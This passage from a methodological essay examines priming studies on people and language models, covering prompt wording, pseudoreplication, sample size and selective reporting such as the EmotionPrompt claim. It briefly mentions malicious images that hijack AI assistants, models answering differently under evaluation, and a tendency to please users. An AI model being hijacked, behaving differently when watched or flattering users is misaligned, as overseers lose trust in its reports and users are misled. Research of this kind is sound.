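They then switched off the ten attention heads most closely linked to priming in two pairs of models. In the base version of LLaMA 3, this reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the tuned version, switching off the selected heads reduced the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97. This is causal evidence, and it suggests that two versions of the same network produce the effect in different ways, so at most one of them can be producing it the way people do.

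### Larger shifts: pronouns and nudges

Two other studies report effects on choices that matter more than sentence patterns. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether one person's pronoun affects the pronoun a model chooses for someone else. Five open models filled the blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in 360 sentences, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", which does not reveal the customer's gender.

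Some prompts began with another sentence, "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." Here "she" refers to the technician, so the customer's gender is still unknown. Other prompts replaced "she" with "he", or began with an unrelated sentence such as "The sky is blue".

All five models tended to repeat the gender from the first sentence, and the shift was larger after a feminine pronoun. The two gendered primes differ by only one word, so the comparison between them is well controlled. It is less clear which direction a priming effect should take. A writer might prefer "he" for the customer after "she" for the technician, to keep the two people apart, and Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured opposite genders. The results support a directional effect if the researcher predicted repetition, but only sensitivity to context if either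 outcome would have counted as priming.

The comparison with "The sky is blue" is limited in a different way, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities has moved but not in which direction. A shift from .50 to .56 and a shift from .50 to .44 both score about 0.01 bits. By this measure, the gendered sentences shifted the probabilities more than the unrelated sentences did in four of the models. In Llama they did not, so the size of the shift there is no evidence that gender had a special effect.

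Kumar and colleagues also report that 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, show a dependence on context that goes beyond copying the earlier pronoun. These percentages call for caution because the printed formula can't produce them. A pair counts if its score is above zero, meaning that swapping the sentences changes the relationship between the two pronouns by more than the sum of the pronouns' separate shifts. But the formula calculates that relationship by multiplying the two separate averages, so the score can never be above zero. The percentages must come from some other calculation, perhaps because the formula contains a notation error. Even if they are correct, the study can't support the claim that the mechanism is humanlike, because no people did the task.

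*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) includes human data. A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers people towards one of them without removing the others. Eight models, all since superseded, played a game that an earlier team had designed for people. The player chose one of several baskets, each with a hidden number of prizes of each type, and could first spend points to uncover the numbers. In half of the games, the player could accept one basket as the default before uncovering any numbers.

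Offering a basket as the default had a large directional effect. People chose the basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. When it was the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always chose it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it at close to the human rate. The same rule selected the basket in games with and without the offer, so the comparison separates the effect of the offer from the appeal of the basket.

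The study by Cherep and colleagues does not show that people and models decide in the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything. GPT-4o Mini paid to uncover far more than people did, often in multiples of five, as if uncovering whole rows or columns. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models' tendency to please users may be one cause of their sensitivity to nudges, but they did not test this.

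### When the cue carries usable information

It would be odd to call the effect of the default a bias, because the default basket was also a good choice. It had the most prizes in total, which makes it the best basket whenever all prizes are worth the same. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 148 points without the default, slightly less than the 150 expected from random play. With the default it averaged about 180, close to the 184 that perfect play earns.

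Early suggestions are a better test of whether models are too easily led, because the program chose the suggested basket at random. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. GPT-4o matched people without a suggestion, at 171 points, but earned at most 159 with one. The suggestion did carry some information, though, because it revealed the basket's highest number for free.

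Contextual priming has to come from material that is irrelevant to the task. If somebody doing the task well would use the cue, a shift in the model's output may just show that the model has processed the prompt correctly.

Cai and colleagues introduced the user to ChatGPT as a British or an American student, then asked for associates of words such as "bonnet", which is part of a car in Britain and a hat in America. The replies fitted the American meaning 46% of the time when the user was American and 36% when the user was British. This result is difficult to classify. The introduction looks like small talk, and its mention of "New York" could have primed American meanings. But a considerate person would make the same adjustment on purpose, because an American who says "bonnet" probably means a hat.

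One way to separate these explanations is to keep the same words but remove the information about the user, for example by having the user mention that a neighbour is an American student in New York. If the shift were just as large, the model would not be using the introduction to work out what the user means. If the shift disappeared, the original result would be a sensible inference about the user.

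Kumar and colleagues' experiment has this structure, since the first pronoun refers to someone else. But when the models had to choose which of two people the blank referred to, they were right only 45% to 74% of the time. If a model takes the blank to mean the technician, it has misread the sentence, but the earlier "she" is then relevant to filling the blank. Researchers can't assume that a cue is uninformative to a model just because it is uninformative to them.

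Even the calendar in the kettle example may carry some information. Writers usually mention details for a reason, and a text that describes a kind man pictured on the wall may be more likely than most to continue with a kind act. A base model is meant to predict how texts continue, so a small shift towards "Yes" could be correct. But the calendar is irrelevant when an assistant is applying the shop's policy for a customer, and the same shift would then be a fault. A researcher therefore has to specify the task before calling a cue irrelevant.

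## Sample size and what counts as an independent observation

### Why small studies exaggerate

Small samples were the most visible weakness of the early priming experiments. If the true effect size were 0.42, Schimmack's corrected estimate for old-age primes, only about one in five studies as large as the walking experiment would detect it.

Small studies that reach significance overestimate the effect. In a study this small, only an observed *d* of about 0.75 or more is significant, so significant results would average about 0.98. The two walking studies averaged 0.92, which is roughly what significant results from small studies would average if the true effect were less than half that size. With 100 people per group, about 84% of studies would reach significance and those would average 0.46, so most of the overestimate would disappear.

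The results of small studies also vary widely by chance. With 15 people per group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.37, so an estimate can be 0.7 too high or too low. In the old-age priming studies that Schimmack collected for Replication Index, *d* ranges from −0.05 to 1.26.

Low power also raises the share of published successes that are false. Suppose one prime in ten has a true effect of 0.42 and the rest have no effect. Out of 1,000 experiments with 15 people per group, about 20 will detect a real effect and about 22 will show an effect in the predicted direction by chance, so more than half of the successes are false. With 100 people per group, the real successes rise to 84 and the false ones stay at 22. Kahneman made the same general point about low power in 2017, citing a paper from 1969.

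### Comparing people with themselves

Some priming effects, such as semantic priming, replicate well, and experimental design may be part of the reason. Semantic priming experiments usually compare each person's responses in two conditions (a within-person design), whereas the walking study compared different people (a between-person design).

Testing the same people in both conditions can make a study much more sensitive. For two separate groups of *n* people, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*). If the same *n* people take part in both conditions, it is about √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores. With 30 people split into two groups of 15, *d* must be at least 0.75 to be significant. If the same 30 people did both conditions and their scores correlated at 0.8, a *d* of about 0.24 would be significant. Giving each person dozens of trials helps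 further, because it makes their average scores more stable, which raises *r*.

The psychologists Jeffrey Sherman and Andrew Rivers made this argument in *There's nothing social about social priming*, which drew published commentaries. In their reply, *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* (2021), they point to within-person effects that many laboratories have found. One comes from the weapons identification task, in which people see a Black or a white face and must then quickly say whether a picture shows a gun or a tool. They write that all the commentators, including the critics, agreed that a study's design affects whether it replicates.

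The critics still doubted that these within-person effects were as secure as Sherman and Rivers suggested. Christine Harris and colleagues found it "awkward" that the pair cited individual papers instead of large preregistered replications. Sherman and Rivers replied that the best-known tasks had been replicated thousands of times, with some of those replications preregistered, and that nobody objects when researchers cite semantic priming in the same way. They also complained that the critics kept asking for a replicable social priming effect and then rejected the within-person examples as not true social priming.

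That complaint is fair if the dispute is about everything that could be called "social priming", but it is weaker for behavioural priming. The weapons task measures a quick response to a picture that follows the face almost immediately, whereas the walking study measured a different kind of behaviour some time after the prime. The experiments therefore differ in more than their design, and success with the weapons task doesn't show that the walking study would work if the same people did both conditions.

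Low power also can't explain why the close replications average almost zero. It makes each study likely to miss a real effect, but it doesn't lower the average across many studies. If the true effects were around 0.4, the 52 independent replications should have averaged about that, but they averaged 0.002. Sherman and Rivers say they don't attribute the failures solely or mainly to low power, and don't know how many between-person effects would survive a wider test.

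### A thousand runs of one prompt

A researcher can put the same question to a language model with the prime and with the control, and the model has no memory of the first version when it answers the second. Thousands of runs may cost only a few dollars. But a thousand runs of one prompt measure only the model's response to that prompt, so the researcher still has a sample of one prompt.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on models, gives the example of a researcher who generates 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units.

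A short derivation shows how much difference it makes. Suppose a researcher uses *m* different primes in each condition and runs each of them *k* times. In the kettle example, the primes could be "kind", "gentle" and "caring", with a matching set of neutral words. Each result is the sum of three parts:

result = condition average + deviation of this prime + deviation of this run

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the second part, the spread between primes in the same condition, and *e* the standard deviation of the third, the spread between runs of the same prime. Averaging over *m* primes divides the variance *s*² by *m*. The condition has *mk* runs in total, so averaging over them divides *e*² by *mk*. The two conditions have separate primes and separate runs, so their variances add:

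Var(difference) = 2(*s*²/*m* + *e*²/(*mk*))

The number of runs per prime, *k*, appears only in the second term, so adding runs shrinks that term towards zero but leaves 2*s*²/*m* unchanged.

Suppose that *s* is 5 percentage points and *e* is 50, the standard deviation of a single answer scored 0 for "No" and 100 for "Yes" when the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the model answers "Yes" 8 points more often after the primes than after the controls. The *z* score is 8 divided by the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, and a *z* above 1.96 is significant.

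| Design in each condition | Standard error (points) | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| One prime, 1,000 runs, ignoring the spread between primes | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| One prime, 1,000 runs | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| One prime, 1,000,000 runs | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 primes sharing 1,000 runs | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 primes, one run each | 2.2 | 3.6 |

With 1,000 runs of one prime, the correct *z* is 1.1, although the naive calculation gives 3.6, which looks like strong evidence. A million runs would barely change the correct figure, but spreading the same 1,000 runs over 30 primes raises it to 3.1. The naive standard error is nearly right for the last design in the table, where each run uses a new prime.

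The naive test is also likely to find an effect when there is none. Suppose kindness has no effect on refunds, but individual words still shift the answer, with a spread of 5 points. If a researcher compares one kind word with one neutral word and runs each 1,000 times, the naive test will be significant about 55% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 runs of each, it will be significant about 85% of the time. More runs make a false positive more likely and its p-value smaller, whereas in a study of people a larger sample usually makes a false positive less convincing.

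A researcher with only one prime also can't know *s*. The correct *z* of 1.1 assumes a spread of 5 points, which someone who has tested only "kind" and "tall" can't check.

### Words are a sample too

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers comparing nouns with verbs, for example, would test a few dozen of each on a group of people. In their statistics, they accounted for variation between people but treated the chosen words as if they were the only nouns and verbs in the language. The results could therefore support a claim about new people reading the same words, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

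In 2012 the psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the argument to social psychology, where experiments often use a small set of photographs or stories. They recommended statistical models that treat both the people and the materials as samples from larger populations.

Besides having small groups, the walking study has the same weakness. It used one list of old-age words, which included "Florida", and Schimmack suggests that this word could have slowed students down by evoking a laid-back South. Testing a thousand more students on the same list couldn't settle whether old age or Florida was responsible, so a second list without "Florida" would have been more useful.

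Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, apply Judd and colleagues' argument to models but worry about the opposite mistake. Many studies run each prompt only once, so an unusual answer can look like an effect of the prompt. This matters when comparing particular prompts. One run of each prime can be enough to compare the average effect of many primes, as the last row of the table shows.

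The outcome questions are part of the sample too. Thirty words for kindness, each followed by the kettle question, would show how kindness words affect the kettle decision. To make a claim about leniency, the researcher would also need other decisions, such as ones about a late library book or a missed deadline. Using the same questions with the prime and the control works like a within-person design, because a question that nearly always gets a "Yes" does so in both conditions. But the effect of the prime may still differ between questions, and only more questions can average that out.

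The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each prime and analyse the averages, so that 30 primes count as 30 observations. Researchers who include several rewordings also need to choose their tests carefully. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) study surveys in which models answer as invented consumers, and show that standard tests, including the sign test, become invalid when the data contain several wordings of the same prompt. They propose using a permutation test instead, which shuffles the condition labels many times to find out how large a difference can arise by chance.

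### Thirty pictures, and one pair of coloured tables

Ong's study of visual priming, published in April 2026, uses the right unit of analysis in one experiment and the wrong one in another. In the experiment on kindness and aggression, three image generators produced 30 pictures for each category. Each model made 200 choices with every picture, for a total of 12,000 choices per model. Ong calls these choices rounds of a repeated game, but the printed prompts always include the statement that there were no prior rounds, so the 200 choices for each picture are separate answers to the same opening question.

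Ong correctly treated each picture as one observation, counting the defections for each and comparing the 30 scores in one category with the 30 in the other. For Qwen 2.5 VL, the aggressive or selfish pictures produced about 17 more defections per 200 choices. That difference is about 5.3 times its standard error, which is still strong evidence of an effect. Treating all 6,000 choices in each category as independent would have nearly doubled that ratio, to about 10.

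Ong's figures also give a realistic value for *s*. Qwen's scores for the kind pictures had a standard deviation of 13 defections out of 200, or 6.5 percentage points. Chance variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 5.6 points between pictures meant to show kindness. The same calculation gives about 12 points for Pixtral, another model. The 5 points in the worked example are therefore about right for Qwen but too low for Pixtral.

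Thirty pictures may amount to fewer than 30 independent observations. Ong notes that one generator often returned very similar pictures, with the same characters and framing and only an object changed, for instance from money to burgers. A researcher learns little more from a near copy than from running the original again. Every picture also preceded the same game with the same pay-offs, so the study did not test other decisions, as Ong acknowledges.

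The results for Pixtral show another limit, because adding a picture changed its behaviour more than the picture's content did. It defected in 74 rounds out of 200 with no picture, in an average of 126 with a kind one, and in an average of 147 with an aggressive or selfish one. Adding a kind picture raised defection by 52 rounds, and changing the content from kind to selfish raised it by about 20 more. Ong suggests that pictures may distract the models, but leaves the question for later work.

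In the colour experiment, Ong put the pay-offs in a picture of a table. One version shaded mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, and the other reversed the colours. Each model made 1,000 choices with each version, so the sample is large if we count choices but contains only one pair of tables.

| Model | Defections, cooperation in green | Defections, defection in green |
|---|---|---|
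| GPT-4o | 13 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 380 | 964 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 408 | 463 |
| Pixtral | 30 | 123 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 582 | 600 |

Ong used a chi-square test, which treats every choice as independent, and reported significant effects for four of the six models. The p-value is .013 for Qwen and less than 10⁻¹⁶⁹ for Gemini.

Nobody knows how much the results would vary with other shades of green, other layouts or other pay-offs. As a rough guide, we can use the spread of 5 points from the worked example. Qwen's difference of 5.5 points then has a *z* of about 0.7, which is no evidence of a general preference for green. Gemini's difference of 58 points has a *z* of about 8, or 3.4 if the spread is 12 points, so its result would probably hold for similar tables. The differences for GPT-4o and Pixtral, 7 and 9 points, are harder to judge. Both models rarely defected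 with the first version, so their defection rates have less room to vary between tables, but we would need to test more tables to measure how much they vary.

Ong does not formally test a possible remedy for the colour effect, explaining that a single pair of images "prevents reliable estimation of variance". The same objection applies to the test of the colour effect itself.

### How much prompts and runs vary

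Researchers can measure the two kinds of spread directly. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each model–prompt combination 100 times. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality. The percentages below show how much of the variance came from each source. The last figure, for the model–prompt combination, is what remains after subtracting the others.

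| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

In a study of a single model, the spread between prompts includes both the prompt row and the combination row. For originality, these add up to 48.5%, compared with 10.6% for repeated runs. So even with one run of each prompt, most of the uncertainty about an average comes from the choice of prompts. For the number of ideas, the choice of prompts becomes the larger source once each prompt has been run three times. In the kettle example, this takes 100 runs of each prime. The ratio between the two sources depends heavily on the task and the measure, so no single number of runs is right for every study.

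These figures probably overstate the effect of harmless rewording. Five of the ten prompts used techniques meant to improve the answers, such as asking the model to adopt a creative persona, and only four made minor changes such as a paraphrase or spelling mistakes. The study also used a fixed stimulus, since all 12,000 answers are about a plastic bottle.

Repeated runs added almost no information in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), which tested whether models rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times, as people tend to. Four models scrolled through simulated social media feeds in which one of 100 statements kept appearing, then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers made 10 versions of the feeds for each statement and ran each version three times. The ratings from the three runs were practically identical, even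 at a temperature of 1, so two-thirds of the study's 336,000 ratings were near-copies.

Differences between statements and between feeds mattered far more, accounting for 24% and 25% of the variance in ratings, respectively. Running one arbitrarily chosen statement and feed 3,000 times would have given a very precise estimate for that combination only.

Bouleimen and colleagues include statements and feeds in their statistical model, which is better than counting every rating as independent. But the model lets statements differ only in their average rating and assumes that repetition affects them all equally, although a separate analysis in the paper found a smaller boost for statements that already had high ratings. In that analysis, which has one data point per statement, the boost to Qwen's truth ratings is 0.91 points, almost 8 standard errors from zero. The statistical model with statements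 and feeds puts the average boost at 1.01 points, with a *t* value of 37, meaning that it lies 37 standard errors from zero. Qwen's effect is secure by either method, but Llama's boost of 0.10 points, with a *t* of 3.5, may not be.

A result can remain uncertain when there are few items, even if there are many answers. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an analysis of 20 items with 84 answers each. A standard test gave a p-value of .025 for one effect on harmful answers. When the researchers resampled whole items, keeping each item's 84 answers together, the p-value rose to .18. They attribute the rise to a known problem with rare events, since some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, and they keep .025 as their main result. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, which supports their explanation. Still, testing more items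 would provide better evidence than choosing between the two tests.

### When rewording reverses the result

For some tasks, *s* is very large. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied models that act with little direction in public service scenarios. In an education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. With two paraphrases of that prompt, it did so in 0% and 100% of runs. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but gaps that large are very unlikely to arise from chance variation between runs.

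Wording also has large effects on models' responses to moral dilemmas. Lin describes experiments by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier report about the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The main result disappeared when the same model received reworded prompts with the same meaning. In the formula, *m* was one for the original finding, so its runs couldn't show how much the result depended on the wording.

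Other effects hold up well when the prompt is reworded. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three instructions that make programming agents produce more reasoning than they need, such as a request to consider several approaches. All four paraphrases of each instruction increased reasoning in all three models, while control text of the same length left it almost unchanged. The size of the increase varied more with wording. For example, one instruction multiplied reasoning by 3.0 in its concise form and by 6.7 in its wordy form. An experiment with a single wording would have got the direction right but could have misjudged the size by a factor of two.

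*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also found that rewording mattered less than the effect under study, that of the setting in which a model was deployed. Changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons between choices, while changing the wording did so in 10%. The effect of the setting also appeared under the new wording. The study used only one alternative wording, so it gives a limited idea of how much results vary across wordings.

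These two studies concern instructions and deployment settings, which can reasonably affect a model's response. A prime is supposed to be irrelevant, and its effect is usually smaller. When results differ by 10 or 20 points between wordings, an effect of 8 points is easy to miss, though a tripling of the amount of reasoning would still be easy to see. Studies of priming therefore need more prompts than studies of strong instructions do.

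### Claims about one exact prompt

A researcher could object that some claims don't need a sample of prompts. If a shop's refund assistant always runs with the same opening text, the shop may want to know only what that text does. Lin accepts such claims if they take the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y."

The objection is correct for such a claim. The claim doesn't generalise to other primes, so *s* drops out of the formula and the naive *z* of 3.6 is the right one. The shop can conclude that replacing "tall" with "kind" in its opening text changes the answer to the kettle question. It still needs a sample of customers' questions, because the assistant will have to answer other questions too.

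One prompt can also be enough in security research. Ong cites work on malicious images that hijack AI assistants. An attacker needs only one image that works, so a single reliable example proves the weakness exists. Likewise, the 1,000 runs with each coloured table show that this pair of pictures changes Gemini's choices.

But claims about priming are seldom this narrow. Ong hypothesises that models are more likely to choose whatever is shaded green, and a single pair of tables is only one example. Similarly, a claim that kindness makes a model more lenient covers "gentle" and "caring" as well as "kind", so the formula must again include the spread between words.

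*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests models on classic psychology experiments, used one fixed scenario for each version of an experiment. It lists as a limitation that its result on how wording frames a choice comes from a single pair of scenarios and may not hold for others.

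## Flexible measures and selective reporting

A study with a large sample can still mislead if the researcher decides what to report after seeing the results. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose measures, exclusions or statistical tests based on the results they give. In studies of language models, researchers can also choose prompts and settings this way. Unlike publication bias, which affects which studies are published, analytic flexibility affects the results reported within a study.

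### How ordinary choices produce false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how much such choices matter. They drew random data for groups of 20 imaginary people from a single population, so every significant difference was a false positive. One planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They then allowed the researcher a few common choices and counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples gave at least one significant result.

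| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Control for sex, or look for an effect that differs by sex | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
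| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who uses all four choices is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist.

Adding data can lead to the false positives in the second row, even though more data usually makes a result more reliable, because the p-value moves up and down as data arrive. A researcher who keeps checking can stop when it happens to be below .05. In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 people per group, tested again after adding one person to each group, and gave up at 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop.

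"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment, run to show that these choices can support the impossible claim that hearing a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After an adjustment for father's age, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = .040).

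The full report of the same experiment includes details that the short version left out. The experiment used 34 students and three songs, and the students answered 12 questions, including how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. The researchers checked the results after roughly every 10 students. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was .33. The short version contained only true statements and met the reporting standards of the time.

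### Why one test can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that it isn't a sufficient defence for researchers to say they ran only one analysis, as many would. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. If different data would have led to a different test, the p-value has to account for that test too, even though nobody ran it.

They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appears only in men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result seems to confirm the theory, and the researcher may honestly feel that the analysis followed from it.

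Gelman and Loken criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data. They accept that this is odd, but point out that anyone who uses p-values has already agreed to reason about hypothetical data. They don't accuse researchers of cheating, or even of knowing that their analysis depended on the results.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they and many colleagues readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Researchers saw this as a minor offence, like jaywalking, until simulations showed how much damage it did. Simmons and colleagues estimate that almost no psychologists preregistered their studies in 2010, so readers of the classic priming experiments usually can't tell which choices the researchers made before seeing the data.

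The rudeness experiment by Bargh and colleagues could be analysed in several ways. Because 21 of the 34 students never interrupted, a researcher could count those 21 as waiting ten minutes and compare average waiting times, compare the share of students who interrupted, or compare waiting times among only the 13 who did. The three groups also allowed several comparisons. The p-value is therefore hard to interpret without a record of what Bargh and colleagues planned, although this doesn't show that they picked the most favourable analysis.

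In the unpublished reruns of the professor study, only men showed the effect, and the researchers could choose which subgroup to analyse. A sex difference is easy to explain afterwards, for instance by noting that soccer hooligans are usually men. But if there is no effect and the sample is half men and half women, testing everyone and then each sex separately gives about an 11% chance of at least one significant result. In the 23-laboratory replication, researchers dealt with this by planning the comparison between men and women in advance.

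Small studies make flexibility more tempting, because an honest analysis will usually miss a real effect. Simmons and colleagues now say that nobody can consistently get significant results from underpowered studies without selective analysis or implausible luck. They regret recommending a minimum of 20 people per group, and would now assume that a study with fewer than 50 per group is underpowered unless there is evidence otherwise. By that standard, the walking experiment's two successes with 15 people per group are suspicious, although unpublished failures could also explain them.

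Choices during analysis are only part of the problem. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 of the original *d*.

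These figures suggest that an honest change of analysis weakens many findings but seldom reverses them, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the analysts received data that others had already collected, so they couldn't undo a decision to stop collecting data early or recover a measure that the original team had left out. They also had no reason to search for a significant result. The project therefore shows how much analyses differ without showing how far a motivated researcher could push them.

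### The same freedom in a model study

A study of a language model has most of these choices and several new ones. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh note that researchers who use models as survey respondents often don't disclose how they chose the model, the persona it plays, the framing of the question, the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt. The kettle study would involve choices like these:

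| Choice | Reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Kind", "gentle" or "caring"; the calendar before or after the question |
| Temperature | 0, 0.7 or 1 |
| Model version | The newest release, an older one, or several |
| Answer parser | Read only the first word of the reply, or look for "yes" anywhere in it |
| Refusals and unclear replies | Leave them out, count them as "No", or ask again |
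| Model used as judge | Which model decides whether a reply grants the refund, and what instructions it receives |

The answer parser, the program that turns each reply into a "Yes" or a "No", can decide the result. Suppose the researcher runs the kind and tall versions 1,000 times each. In the kind version, the model answers "Yes" 500 times, "No" 380 times, and something else, such as "offer store credit", 120 times. In the tall version, the figures are 500, 480 and 20.

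| Treatment of other replies | "Yes" after kind | "Yes" after tall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "No" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| Leave out | 56.8% | 51.0% | 5.8 points |
| Count as "Yes", because store credit is lenient | 62.0% | 52.0% | 10 points |

The first rule shows no effect, the second gives a p-value of about .01, and the third gives a much smaller one. These p-values apply only to this exact pair of prompts. All three rules are defensible, and a researcher who looked at the replies before choosing one could sincerely believe it was the obvious choice. The full counts are more informative than any single percentage because they show that the prime mainly replaced "No" with a compromise.

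Running the experiment again with new settings creates more chances of success. Five kind words, two temperatures and two models make 20 separate experiments. If the prime changes nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 give a p-value above .05 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If only an increase in leniency counts as success, each test has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across all the tests falls to 40%. Parsing the same replies in different ways raises that chance less than new runs do, because the results are correlated.

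Statisticians can correct for 20 tests by requiring a smaller p-value for each. Simmons and colleagues rejected this as a general remedy because researchers make so many informal choices that nobody knows how many tests to correct for. In a study of a language model, a complete log of the requests would at least show how many prompts and settings the researcher had tried.

The 64% figure assumes that the prime changes nothing. Suppose instead that individual kind words shift the rate of "Yes" up or down, with the same spread of 5 points as before, but that kindness has no effect on average. A researcher who tries 20 kind words and reports the best will find an increase of about 9 points on average, and the increase will persist in further runs with the same word.

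This makes selective reporting harder to detect with models than with people. A lucky result in psychology will probably fail a close replication with new participants, whereas a prompt that was published because it happened to work best will probably work again with the same model and settings. The result is real for that prompt, but the claim about kindness is still false, and researchers can only find this out by testing new wordings.

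### How much the configuration can matter

Researchers who study models can also show how wide the range of defensible results is, because trying another configuration takes little effort. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) does this for "silicon samples", sets of model-generated answers meant to stand in for those of human respondents. To produce one, a researcher has to choose a model, its sampling settings, the prompt format, and how much to tell the model about each person it is supposed to imitate.

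In the first of two studies, Cummins built 252 configurations for generating silicon samples on two social-psychological scales. A good silicon sample should rank participants in the same order as the human data, reproduce the spread of their answers, and show the same correlation between the scales. The configurations varied substantially on all three criteria, and those that did well on one often did poorly on another. A researcher could therefore make a configuration look good by choosing the criterion after seeing the results.

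In the second study, Cummins took a published use of silicon samples and tried 66 alternative configurations, comparing the pattern of associations among the answers from each with the pattern in the human data. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from .23 to .84, which means they shared between about 5% and 71% of their variance (the square of the correlation). Depending on the configuration, a researcher could conclude that models imitate people well or hardly at all.

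These studies concern imitation rather than priming, so they don't show how much a priming effect would vary. But priming studies involve many of the same choices, and the effects researchers look for are usually small.

### EmotionPrompt: the best of eleven sentences

EmotionPrompt is a clear example of selective reporting about language models. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that models solved problems better when the prompt included an emotional sentence such as "This is very important to my career". The sentence contains nothing that helps solve the problem, so the method resembles priming, although it is also an open request for effort. They tested 11 such sentences on six models and claimed a relative improvement of 115%.

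A relative improvement of 115% means the score more than doubles, for instance from 20% correct to 43%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* that the claim rested on the best-performing sentence. When they averaged the published results over all the sentences, the relative improvement was 4.42% on tasks from the BIG-Bench collection and 2.58% across all the benchmarks.

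Some exaggeration is inevitable with this method. If 11 sentences work equally well and their measured results differ only by chance, the best result will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The claim would have been fair if Li and colleagues had used one set of tasks to choose the best sentence and another to measure its effect.

Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own experiment in June 2024. They picked 150 problems from each of five reasoning benchmarks, checking by hand that none was faulty, and gave all 750 to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3. Each model answered every problem with and without an emotional sentence, at a temperature of 0. The researchers drew the sentence for each problem at random from the original ones, leaving out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem. They extracted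 the answers with a program, used GPT-4o for the difficult cases, and double-checked by hand.

Accuracy rose by 1% overall, which was not significant (p = .74), and no model improved significantly on any benchmark. The 1% may be partly due to rounding, because if the test pooled all 4,500 answers in each condition, a p-value of .74 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 percentage points.

Drawing the sentences at random was a good decision, because the result describes the whole set rather than a hand-picked sentence. But the experiment was a conceptual replication, with different problems and mostly different models, and it had little chance of reproducing the original relative gain of 115%. A gain that large is possible only if the starting score is below 47%, but Vaugrante and colleagues describe overall accuracy as nearly perfect and recommend harder problems for future tests. The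 recalculation from the published results is therefore better evidence against the headline claim than the new experiment is.

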